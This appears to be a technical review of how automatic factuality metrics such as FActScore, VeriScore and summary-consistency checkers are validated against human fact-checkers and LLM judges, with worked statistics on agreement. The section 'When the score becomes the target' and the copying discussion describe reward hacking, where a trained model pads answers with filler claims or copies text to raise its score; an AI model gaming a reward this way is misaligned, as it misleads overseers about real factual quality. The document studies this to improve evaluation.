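# Validating automated factuality metrics against human fact-checkers and LLM judges

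## Factuality scores and the measurement of agreement

A factuality score is an automatic measure of how much of a text has factual support. Researchers apply such scores mostly to long answers from large language models. These answers tend to mix right and wrong statements, so a single true-or-false verdict on the whole text is of little use. A scoring program instead splits the answer into short statements, looks up evidence for each, and reports the share that the evidence supports. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early and widely used example, with an estimated error of under 2%.

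Researchers use factuality scores to compare models, and since 2023 developers have also used them to train models. In training, the score serves as a reward, a number that the model is trained to increase. Both uses assume that the score agrees with what a careful fact-checker would find. To test that assumption, researchers compare the score with reference labels, which are judgements of the same text by crowdworkers, experts or another model. That model is often an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade text, for example by counting its factual errors.

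### From an answer to a number

Suppose someone asks a model about Ilse Marrow, a botanist invented for this example, and it answers: "Ilse Marrow was a Scottish botanist, born in Dundee in 1871. Dundee lies on the Firth of Tay. She catalogued the mosses of Skye, won the Harcastle Medal in 1909, and was the most charming scientist of her generation."

The program first extracts claims, also called atomic facts, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information. Each claim has to make sense alone, so "she" becomes "Ilse Marrow". *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) restricts extraction to verifiable claims, which describe an event or a state that outside sources could confirm. This rule excludes the remark about charm because it is an opinion. Six claims remain if "born in Dundee in 1871" counts as two and five if it counts as one, and this choice changes the final score.

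The program next retrieves evidence, either from a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or from a web search. VeriScore, the metric of Song and colleagues, sends each claim to Google as a query and keeps up to ten results. A verifier, usually another language model, then compares the claim with the evidence and labels the claim supported or unsupported. The table below shows how the Marrow answer might score, with two extra columns that are not part of the program's input.

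| Claim | Evidence found | Label | Actually true? | Answers the question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marrow was a Scottish botanist | An encyclopedia entry agrees | Supported | Yes | Yes |
| Marrow was born in Dundee | The same entry agrees | Supported | Yes | Yes |
| Marrow was born in 1871 | The entry gives 1874 | Unsupported | No | Yes |
| Marrow catalogued the mosses of Skye | Nothing; the catalogue exists only on paper | Unsupported | Yes | Yes |
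| Marrow won the Harcastle Medal in 1909 | A web page names her by mistake | Supported | No | Yes |
| Dundee lies on the Firth of Tay | A map site agrees | Supported | Yes | No |

The last step, aggregation, computes factual precision, which is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of extracted claims. Here it is 4/6, or 0.67.

*VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original VeriScore takes about 100 seconds to score an average answer of 14 sentences, with 14 calls to the extraction model, 23 searches and 23 calls to the verifier. That delay is manageable for a benchmark but harder to accommodate in training, which may require scoring a great many answers. The paper's faster replacement does both extraction and verification in one pass of one small model.

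Precision alone has an obvious weakness. A model that answered only "Ilse Marrow was a Scottish botanist" would score 1.0. The usual remedy is to add a measure of how much the answer covers. True recall would require a list of every fact that a good answer should contain, and for an open question nobody can write that list, as *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Researchers therefore pick a number K, which stands for how many supported facts a user wants. With S supported claims out of N:

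- precision P = S / N
- recall at K, R = S / K, with a ceiling of 1
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 when S is 0

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low when either part is low. With K = 8, the Marrow answer has a recall of 0.5 and an F1@K of 0.57, while the one-sentence answer scores 0.22. With K = 4, the same Marrow answer scores 0.80.

The choice of K affects F1@K considerably, and papers set it differently. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims that the tested models produce in a given domain. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5 as the underlying model, uses the median number of supported claims instead. Both methods make K depend on which models are compared, so F1@K figures from two papers are rarely comparable. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) avoids the problem by reporting precision alongside the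 number of supported claims, termed the detail level.

### True, supported and relevant

The table separates three properties that are easily confused. A claim is supported if a stated source backs it. Min and colleagues chose this standard deliberately, arguing that the truth of a statement should depend on a source its readers trust, and did not try to settle what is true everywhere. This makes the task feasible, but it also means the label can differ from the truth. The claim about mosses is true but unsupported because the search found nothing, and the claim about the medal is supported but false because the source is wrong.

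The first kind of gap is probably more common. Annotators working for Song and colleagues checked 320 claims against search results and found 55% supported and under 3% contradicted. The evidence was inconclusive for nearly all the rest. Song and colleagues then merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into one unsupported label, as most later work does. An unsupported claim in such a metric is usually one the search did not confirm, so a precision of 0.67 does not mean that a third of the statements are false. The evidence source has a large effect on precision for the same reason. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) checked the claims in one set of biographies against web search and then against each person's Wikipedia article. For models that give long answers, precision was about twenty points lower with Wikipedia.

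The sentence about the Firth of Tay is true and supported, but it is not about Marrow. Amatya and colleagues call such a statement a filler claim. Standard precision counts it in full, and without it the Marrow answer would score 3/5, or 0.60. F1@K does not correct for this, since a filler claim raises recall as well. Ten more correct facts about Dundee would teach the reader nothing about Marrow, but they would raise the answer's precision to 0.88 and its F1@8 from 0.57 to 0.93.

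### Three levels of agreement

Whether a factuality score agrees with a reference depends on the level of comparison. At the claim level, researchers measure how often the metric and the reference give the same label to the same claim. At the response level, they check whether the two give similar scores to the same answer. At the system level, they average scores over many answers and check whether the metric and the reference give each model the same average or rank the models in the same order.

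A metric can be accurate at one level and inaccurate at another. With actual truth as the reference, the verifier mislabelled two of the six claims in the Marrow answer, so claim-level agreement is only 67%. Yet the metric's score of 4 good claims out of 6 matches the number that are true, because one error was too strict and the other too lenient.

Averaging scores over hundreds of answers lets errors that raise the score offset errors that lower it, but it doesn't remove errors that mostly go in one direction. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT was the better verifier on individual claims but mostly erred by accepting false ones, so a weaker verifier with balanced errors came closer to the human average.

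Rajendhran and colleagues are among the few to report agreement at all three levels (claim, response and model) for one metric. They compare a fast metric with the slower VeriScore, so their figures show how closely it reproduces VeriScore but not how well either metric agrees with people. In the setting that mirrors real use, the two metrics gave the same label to the same claim in 66% of cases and different labels in 18%. In another 15%, the fast metric never extracted the claim. The correlation was 0.80 for individual responses and 0.94 for the averages of 12 models. The model-level correlation alone would make the two metrics seem nearly interchangeable, despite their disagreement on individual claims.

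Claim-level comparison is difficult because two extractors seldom word a claim identically. In this study, agreement was 24% with exact matching and evidence gathered claim by claim. It rose to 72% when a language model decided which claims were paraphrases. Many studies avoid this problem by giving the reference labellers the claims that the metric has already extracted, but this tests only the verifier and misses extraction errors.

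### Statistics for claim labels

The simplest statistic is accuracy, the share of claims on which the metric and the reference agree. Accuracy does not show whether the errors come from accepting unsupported claims or rejecting supported ones, but sensitivity and specificity do. Sensitivity is the share of claims labeled supported in the reference that the verifier accepts, and specificity is the share of claims labeled unsupported in the reference that it rejects.

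Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out what these two rates do to an average. They treat whole answers that a judge marks correct or incorrect, and the arithmetic is the same for claims. In expectation:

reported share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

At the extreme, a judge that accepts every claim gives every model a score of 100%. A more typical judge might have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If 50% of one model's claims are correct and 90% of another's are, this judge will score them at 60% and 84%. It overstates the weaker model's accuracy and understates the stronger one's, shrinking the gap from 40 points to 24. Researchers can correct part of this distortion with a small sample of human labels.

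The ranking stays the same as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model, but they may differ. Suppose model A gets 70% of its claims right and model B 66%, but B's mistakes sound more plausible, which lowers the judge's specificity on B to 0.5. The judge then scores A at 72% and B at 76%, reversing their order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore treats estimating one model's accuracy and comparing two models as separate tasks, each with its own calibration, and warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest leftover bias can put the wrong one ahead.

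Accuracy is also flawed because two labellers who mostly choose "supported" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest value that difference could have. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two labellers each mark 80% of claims as supported and agree on 80% of claims. If they labelled at random at those rates, both would say "supported" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of claims and both would say "unsupported" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance agreement is therefore 68%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375, so 80% agreement is only a little more than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

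Kappa also depends on how common each label is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agree on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Kappa is 0.18 when nearly all the shared verdicts are "yes", but 0.77 when they split evenly between "yes" and "no". A kappa measured on a weak model's answers, with many unsupported claims, is therefore hard to compare with one measured on a strong model's answers, with few. High accuracy on a strong model's answers is also little proof that a verifier works. If 95% of the claims are supported, a verifier that accepts everything is 95% accurate and has a kappa of 0.

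Human labels are uncertain, so any figure for a metric's agreement with them needs the figure for agreement between humans next to it. In the Amatya paper, two co-authors independently labelled 300 claims, half of which VeriScore had accepted and half rejected. They agreed with each other on 78% (kappa 0.50), and VeriScore agreed with their joint verdict on 84% (kappa 0.65). Where both people had given the same label, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. These last two figures are predictive values, which are calculated separately for each label the metric gave, whereas sensitivity and specificity are calculated separately for each reference label. Amatya and colleagues conclude that VeriScore's precision is, if anything, too low.

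### Statistics for answers and models

For scores of whole answers, most studies report Pearson's correlation (r), which is 1 when the metric's scores and the reference scores lie on a rising straight line and around 0 when they have no linear relation. A metric that scored every answer exactly 20 points too high would still have an r of 1, so correlation alone cannot show that a reported 80% is close to the true score. Checking that requires the difference between the metric's average score and the average reference score, such as the "under 2%" reported for FActScore.

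When only the order of models matters, a rank correlation compares the two orderings and ignores the size of the gaps between scores. System-level figures of either kind rest on few data points, one per model. They are also high when the set mixes very good and very bad models, since almost any metric can tell those apart. In the comparison by Rajendhran and colleagues, there was a clear gap between the closed commercial models and the freely downloadable ones, and some of the 0.94 probably comes from that gap. Someone using the score as a reward wants to know whether the metric can distinguish a model before training from the same model after training, and the 0.94 is weak evidence that it can.

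### When the score becomes the target

Using a factuality metric as a training reward, rather than only to compare existing answers, shifts a model's answers toward whatever scores well. If a model writes many answers to one question and only the top-scoring one is kept, that answer may have won because it is more accurate or because the metric made a mistake in its favour. The more answers there are to choose from, the more likely it is that some of them benefit from such a mistake. A metric whose errors are rare and harmless in ordinary text can therefore fail as a reward, because training makes the rare cases common.

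Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting its flaws, without the improvement it was meant to measure, for example by padding a biography with facts about Dundee. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define it formally in *Correlated Proxies*. They require the measurable reward, or proxy, to correlate with the true goal on the behaviour of a base model, the model before training. Reward hacking has occurred when optimizing the proxy leaves the model worse on the true goal than the base model was. Validation studies usually establish only the correlation, on answers from models that no one had trained against the metric. That correlation does not rule out reward hacking once a model is trained against the metric.

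Reward hacking can occur even when the proxy reward stays correlated with the true reward after training. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) measured this correlation in four simulated environments, before and after training. Reward hacking occurred even where the correlation was clearly positive. The correlation was lower for the trained model, but still high.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimization, or DPO, a training method that recurs in work on factuality. DPO uses a fixed set of answer pairs and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, without generating new answers during training. The preferred answer can be chosen with a factuality score, for example by taking whichever of two biographies has higher precision.

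*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several new answers to the same prompt, the reward scores each one, and training makes answers above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the standard formula can favour longer answers, which is a concern when the reward counts claims.

The difference matters for reward hacking because DPO can exploit only the metric errors in its fixed pairs. In GRPO the model keeps producing new text, and each batch may contain text that exploits an error nobody has seen before.

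Both methods usually include a KL penalty, which penalizes the trained model for moving away from the starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the probabilities that the trained model and a frozen copy of the starting model give to the same text. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text on which the reward is accurate.

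Overoptimization is what happens when training goes too far in spite of this: the reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a large reward model play the part of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimized language models against the small ones, and tracked the large one's score. That score climbed and then fell. For reinforcement learning they fitted the curve

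true reward = d (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α describes the early gain, and β describes how fast the proxy's errors eat into it.

Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the true reward plus well-behaved, independent random noise, true quality would grow more slowly than the score but would never decline. The observed decline points to other errors, such as systematic ones that a model can learn to produce. In their experiments, the KL penalty did not prevent this and acted like stopping the training earlier, although they caution that the result may depend on their settings. DPO-style training shows the same pattern despite having no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits it well, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for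 true quality.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) addresses how far it is safe to optimize against rewards learned from pairwise comparisons. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the permitted KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles the logarithm, so it justifies about twice the KL divergence. The formula does not apply directly to factuality scores, which mostly come from search engines and prompted verifiers, so more preference data would not make VeriScore ignore Dundee.

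A rising reward is therefore no evidence that training has made a model more factual. Experimenters need a judgement that played no part in training, either from people or from a held-out judge (a judge or verifier used only for evaluation). This judgement needs to cover the trained model's own answers, because agreement measured on the starting model's answers may no longer hold for them.

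## Summary-checking metrics and human labels, 2019–2022

Researchers compared factuality metrics with human labels in automatic summarization several years before FActScore. Summaries suit this test because the source document is the evidence, so the metric doesn't need to search for it and a person can check a summary by reading one article. A summary is factually consistent, or faithful, if the article supports everything in it, so a summary that adds a correct fact from outside the article counts as inconsistent.

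Most of the studies use two collections of news articles, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. CNN/DailyMail summaries are about three sentences long and stay close to the article's wording, while XSum summaries are single sentences that reword far more. The usual summarization metric, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Wang, Cho and Lewis point out in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) that adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but leaves nearly all its words in place, so such a count barely changes.

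### How the metrics work

Entailment metrics use a model to predict whether one text follows from another. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced one called FactCC, which was trained without human labels. The researchers made correct variants of sentences from news articles by translating them into another language and back. They made incorrect variants by swapping a name, number or pronoun, or by adding or removing a negation. They trained a language model on about a million of these examples to tell correct variants from incorrect ones.

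FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74% on 503 sentences from real summaries, while the same model trained on general entailment or fact-checking data reached about 52%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, so a metric that accepts every sentence scores 50%. Kryściński and colleagues labelled the test sentences themselves because crowdworkers agreed too little with each other.

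FactCC compares each summary sentence with the whole article. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) found in *SummaC* that entailment models do better with pairs of single sentences, which make up most of their training data. The simpler version of their metric estimates how strongly each article sentence supports each summary sentence, keeps the highest value for each summary sentence, and averages these. In one example, the highest values for three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, for a score of 0.67. The third sentence had no support in the article, yet an entailment model given both full texts scored the summary 0.91. A second version, SummaC-Conv, learns to combine all the values instead of keeping only the highest.

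QAGS, a question-answering metric from Wang and colleagues, generates questions from the summary and answers each one twice, once from the summary and once from the article. The score is the word overlap between the two answers, averaged over all the questions. One summary said that the rugby player Kevin Sinfield had scored his first try of the season, but the article named Joel Moon, so the two answers to the question of who scored did not match.

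*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) introduced a metric of the same name that also generates questions from the article and checks whether the summary answers them. This adds recall to the precision that QAGS measures. The addition raised the correlation with human ratings of relevance from 0.22 to 0.39 but lowered the correlation with consistency ratings from 0.47 to 0.42.

### Error types and confounded correlations

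Wang and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.55 between QAGS and human labels on CNN/DailyMail, nearly twice that of the next best metric. On XSum it was 0.17. To find out which errors metrics catch and which they miss, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, collected labels for 2,250 summaries from nine systems. Three crowdworkers judged every sentence and, if they found an error, chose its type. The seven types fall into three groups:

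- errors within a statement, such as the wrong person, action or date
- errors in the links between statements, such as a pronoun with no clear referent
- statements that a reader cannot check against the article, because the information is not there or the grammar makes no sense

The crowdworkers agreed moderately on whether a sentence was factual (a kappa of 0.58) and less on the type of error (0.39). Their majority vote on factuality closely matched an expert's labels on a small sample (0.86). They found errors in 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries.

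That gap makes a simple correlation misleading. If a metric gives XSum summaries lower scores for any reason, such as their shorter length, it will correlate with the human labels across the whole collection even if it cannot distinguish good XSum summaries from bad ones. Pagnoni and colleagues therefore used partial correlations. In effect, they subtracted the average for the same system and dataset from each metric score and each human label, then correlated what remained. FEQA, a question-answering metric, had seemed to correlate with the human labels across the full collection, but its partial correlation was 0.00.

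FRANK reported that FactCC's partial correlation with human labels was 0.36 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.07 on XSum. QAGS scored 0.13 and −0.02, far below the figures Wang and colleagues reported. FRANK used 10 questions per summary instead of their 20, but Wang and colleagues had still measured 0.41 with 10 questions on their own CNN/DailyMail data, so most of the drop must have other causes. BERTScore had the highest overall correlation, at only 0.27, although it is a general measure of text similarity and was not designed to check facts.

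FactCC was the best metric at catching errors within a statement, the kind its training data imitated, but it was nearly useless for catching errors in the links between statements. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, likewise found that simple artificial errors do not resemble the errors that summarization systems make on XSum.

### System-level and summary-level correlations

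Which of two metrics ranks higher can also depend on whether researchers average scores before or after correlating them with human scores. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) defines a summary-level correlation in addition to the system-level one, which compares the averages of whole systems. For the summary-level correlation, researchers correlate the scores of different systems' summaries of one document, repeat this for every document, and average the correlations.

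In the invented example below, systems X and Y each summarize three documents. With only two systems, a correlation is 1 if the metric ranks them in the same order as people do and −1 if it ranks them in the opposite order.

| Scores for X / Y | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.8 / 0.7 | 0.8 / 0.7 | 0.8 / 0.7 | 0.80 / 0.70 |
| Metric A | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.6 / 0.7 | 1.0 / 0.7 | 0.73 / 0.70 |
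| Metric B | 0.8 / 0.7 | 0.8 / 0.7 | 0.3 / 0.9 | 0.63 / 0.77 |

Metric A gets two of the three documents wrong but the averages right, so its system-level correlation is 1 and its summary-level correlation is −0.33. Metric B's correlations are −1 and 0.33, respectively. Over many documents, system-level correlation is higher for a metric with random errors than for one that consistently scores one system's style higher.

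Published figures often mix system-level and summary-level correlations. *SummEval* (2020), a collection of CNN/DailyMail summaries with human ratings, reported system-level correlations for many metrics, whereas Scialom and colleagues reported summary-level ones on the same collection, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable.

In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) tested system-level correlations on pairs of systems whose automatic scores differed only by the small margins common in practice. On those pairs, ROUGE's correlation with human judgements of summary quality was close to 0.

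### Rankings across datasets and generations of summarizers

*TRUE* (2022) converted 11 datasets, covering summaries, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrases, to the single task of deciding whether a text is consistent with its source, in order to measure errors on individual texts. It scored 12 metrics by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a metric scores a random consistent text higher than a random inconsistent one. Chance performance is 50%.

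The three best metrics were a large entailment model, SummaC, and a question-answering metric called Q², with averages between 80.7% and 81.5%. No other metric averaged above 72.2%. None of the three was best everywhere, and averaging their scores raised the result to 86.0%, which suggests they make different mistakes.

The weaker metrics varied much more across datasets. BERTScore had the best result of any metric on one dialogue dataset, at 87.9%, and the worst on a set of XSum summaries, at 49.5%. In that dialogue dataset, consistent replies share far more words with their source than inconsistent ones, so even a plain count of shared words reached 86.4%. Testing BERTScore on that dataset alone would have greatly overstated how well it measures factuality.

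Results also depend on which systems wrote the summaries. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) combined nine labelled datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact and split it by the age of the summarizer. The oldest group predates the Transformer, the neural network design behind current language models. The newest contains BART, PEGASUS and T5, which were then the best available. The table gives balanced accuracy for six of the nine metrics in the study. DAE is an entailment metric that checks grammatical links between words.

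| Metric | CNN/DailyMail, oldest systems | CNN/DailyMail, newest systems | XSum, newest systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval (question answering) | 80.3 | 61.6 | 65.9 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 70.3 | 67.0 |
| SummaC, simpler version | 76.3 | 63.3 | 56.1 |
| ChatGPT, asked for a yes or no | 74.3 | 66.2 | 62.6 |
| DAE | 69.7 | 59.4 | 73.1 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 63.7 | 61.6 |

QAFactEval was the best metric on the oldest CNN/DailyMail systems but ranked fifth of nine on the newest. DAE ranked sixth on the newest CNN/DailyMail systems and first on the newest XSum systems, probably because it was trained on human labels of XSum summaries. Metrics performed worse on newer CNN/DailyMail systems. Tang and colleagues attribute this decline to older systems making errors that are easier to detect, such as repetition. They found no such steady decline on XSum.

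About 70% of the CNN/DailyMail test summaries came from the oldest group of systems, so a single figure for the whole benchmark mostly reflects errors that newer systems no longer make. The ranking also depended on the cut-off between "consistent" and "inconsistent". The table uses a separate cut-off for each dataset. With a single cut-off for all datasets, QuestEval moved into first place on the newest CNN/DailyMail systems and SummaC-Conv fell from first to fifth, although the leading metrics were too close to rank with certainty.

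### Higher scores from copying

Copying from the article is the easiest way to make a summary faithful. *FEQA* (2020) reports that summaries contain errors more often the more they reword the article, and Wang and colleagues note that an article used as its own summary would get the highest possible score from a metric like theirs. A system's score can therefore rise because the system rewords more accurately or because it rewords less.

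Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, examined whether published improvements came from greater accuracy or from more copying. They measured coverage, the share of a summary's words that appear in the article, and found that systems with higher coverage got higher scores from FactCC, DAE and another entailment metric. To control for copying, they sorted the training examples of Gigaword, a headline-writing dataset, into four groups by coverage and trained BART on each group, with no technique for improving accuracy. Crowdworkers judged 200 summaries from each system.

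| System | Coverage (%) | Judged faithful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Control 1, least copying | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| Control 2 | 60.6 | 79.5 |
| Control 3 | 73.6 | 86.7 |
| Control 4, most copying | 86.9 | 89.2 |
| BART trained on all examples | 76.1 | 83.3 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 |
| Training guided by DAE | 78.2 | 86.3 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 |

Loss truncation drops the training examples with the highest loss, and the DAE method trains only on words that DAE accepts. Both beat ordinary BART by three to four points, but both also copied more. Neither scored above the line joining the four controls, which is at about 87.8% for loss truncation's level of coverage and 87.5% for the DAE method's. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from copying.

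On Gigaword, the extra copying accounts for less than one point along the control line, because ordinary BART was almost four points below the line. But the third control did about as well as either method while copying less, so there is little evidence that the special techniques were needed. On a second dataset, of how-to articles, the DAE method did score above the line.

Human labels also rose with copying in this experiment, correctly, because copied text is usually faithful. Asking people only about faithfulness would not have exposed the shortcut of raising a score by copying more. Models trained by reinforcement learning on such a score can take the same shortcut. Ladhak and colleagues designed a selector that generates one summary with each control and picks the one with the least copying among those that a retrained FactCC accepts. Its summaries were slightly more faithful than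 ordinary BART's and had much lower coverage, which shows that models can improve without copying more. From 2024, researchers looked for other shortcuts by editing summaries to change their scores.

### Errors in the labels

All these comparisons treat the human labels as correct. *TRUE* reexamined 80 examples that all three of the best metrics had got wrong and found that the label was wrong in 35. In a random sample of 100 examples, 10 labels were wrong. At that rate, a perfect metric would disagree with about a tenth of the labels, and the differences of less than one point between the top three metrics are too small to rank them. While merging datasets for AggreFact, Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries with opposite labels in different datasets.

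The definition of an error also varied. In one dataset, Tang and colleagues counted summaries as consistent if their only fault was an omission, an addition or a duplication. Laban and colleagues had treated the same data differently.

Later benchmarks moved from summarizers to large language models. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced LLM-AggreFact, which combines datasets that label whether evidence supports what these models write. It also introduced a small verifier that matched GPT-4's accuracy on the benchmark at 1/400 of the cost. Like FactCC, the verifier was trained on artificial errors, but these came from GPT-4 rather than fixed rules.

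*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found wrong and ambiguous labels in a collection of benchmarks that includes both halves of AggreFact. Checking every example by hand was impractical, so the team built a procedure to pick out suspicious ones for human review. They published one dataset with corrected labels and another with only the ambiguous cases, which may not have a single right answer.

Errors that human annotators miss are a particular problem because a metric loses points for finding them but not for overlooking them. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 1,650 summaries from the DeFacto dataset and found that the human explanations often left errors out. A language model then proposed additional errors, which people accepted or rejected. Two people reviewed 150 examples and agreed 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. This makes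 the labels more complete, but they still lack errors that both the original annotators and the language model overlooked.

Copied wording would still have an effect even if the labels were correct. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) sorted one verifier's mistakes on LLM-AggreFact by cause. The most common cause was a bias toward overlapping words, which accounted for errors on 5.3% of all examples. Failure to combine several pieces of evidence accounted for errors on another 4.6%.

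## FActScore and its estimated error of under 2%, 2023

A metric for summaries can check every statement against the original article, but an answer to an open question has no such source. Min and colleagues therefore chose short biographies, a task that English Wikipedia covers well, and used Wikipedia as the evidence. They first paid people to compute FActScore by hand, then measured how close automatic versions came to the human result. The estimated error of under 2% comes from that comparison.

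### The human study

Min and colleagues sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages, drawing evenly from 20 groups that combined five levels of fame with four regions of the world. The set therefore includes many obscure people. They requested a biography of each person from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which adds a search engine to a language model. After discarding refusals, they had 505 biographies.

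InstructGPT divided the biographies into claims, and annotators corrected the lists, splitting claims in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Other annotators, freelancers with fact-checking experience who had passed a two-hour test, checked each claim against Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. Irrelevant claims were off the subject or elaborated on an earlier false claim. For example, if a biography wrongly lists a TV show among an actor's credits, the claim that it is a TV show is irrelevant. The work took 76 hours and cost about $2,000, or $4 per biography.

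The human scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI. These figures match the published label counts only if irrelevant claims count as failures, so irrelevant claims lowered the human scores. The automatic versions have no label for irrelevance.

Two annotators independently labeled 10% of the data. They agreed on 96% of labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. Min and colleagues do not report kappa, but the label shares imply values of roughly 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. About a fifth of the disagreements were plain mistakes. Most of the others concerned claims with more than one defensible reading, such as "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor". Wikipedia's article is titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)", but Alexander Graham Bell had invented a metal detector decades before Fischer patented one.

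### Three assumptions

A model's FActScore is the factual precision of each answer, averaged over all the answers the model did not refuse to give. Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind this definition:

- Whether the source supports a claim is not open to debate.
- Every claim is equally important.
- Statements in the source do not conflict or overlap.

Biographies and Wikipedia satisfy these assumptions fairly well, but not completely. The Fischer example violates the first. Under the second, a wrong middle name lowers a model's score as much as an invented criminal conviction. The Wikipedia page of the Australian politician Tim Fischer violated the third by giving two different years for the start of his term as ambassador to the Holy See. Wikipedia is also incomplete. When the researchers searched the whole web for 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known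 people, they found support for three.

Because FActScore leaves out refusals, a model could raise its average by declining to write about obscure people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure. Min and colleagues therefore advise reporting the refusal rate and the number of claims per answer alongside the score. Their software also applies a length penalty by default, which lowers the score of answers with fewer than ten claims. The penalty is not part of FActScore's definition, so two papers can report slightly different quantities under that name.

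### The automatic estimators

An automatic version, or estimator, lets InstructGPT extract the claims and replaces the human fact-checker with a verifier. Min and colleagues tried four kinds:

- No evidence: a language model reads the claim and answers "True" or "False" from memory.
- Retrieval: the model first reads five passages from the person's Wikipedia page.
- Nonparametric probability, or NP: a separate model hides each word of the claim in turn and uses Wikipedia text to calculate how likely that word is. The verifier accepts the claim if the average probability is high enough.
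- Retrieval plus NP: the verifier accepts a claim only if both methods accept it.

The language model was either ChatGPT or a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's downloadable LLaMA model, trained to follow instructions. The researchers compared the estimators with people using an "error rate", the gap between the estimated score and the human score for one model. It is not the share of claims that the verifier got wrong.

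The table gives this gap in percentage points. A plus sign means that the estimate was too high.

| Estimator | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Models in the right order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score, for reference | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | |
| Random labels | +7.5 | −8.3 | −21.5 | No |
| LLaMA, no evidence | +7.1 | −7.8 | −34.7 | No |
| NP alone | +14.8 | +13.7 | +1.4 | Yes |
| LLaMA, retrieval | +14.1 | +17.1 | +0.1 | No |
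| LLaMA, retrieval plus NP | −1.4 | +0.4 | −9.9 | Yes |
| ChatGPT, no evidence | +39.6 | +31.7 | +3.3 | No |
| ChatGPT, retrieval | +5.1 | +6.8 | +0.8 | Yes |
| ChatGPT, retrieval plus NP | −5.2 | −4.7 | −8.7 | Yes |

No estimator in the table stays within 2 points of the human score for all three models. LLaMA with retrieval plus NP (LLAMA+NP in the paper) does so for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but is off by 9.9 points on PerplexityAI. ChatGPT with retrieval is within 2 points on PerplexityAI but off by 5 to 7 points on the other two. Getting the error under 2% requires picking the best estimator separately for each model, which can't be done without the human scores. If either of these two methods is used for all three models, its average error is about 4 points.

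### How errors cancel

Suppose that Wikipedia supports 58 of 100 claims. A verifier wrongly accepts 10 of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 10 of the supported ones. It reports a score of exactly 58%, with an error rate of zero, although it has mislabelled 20 claims. Per 100 claims:

- gap in the score = claims wrongly accepted − claims wrongly rejected
- claims mislabelled = claims wrongly accepted + claims wrongly rejected

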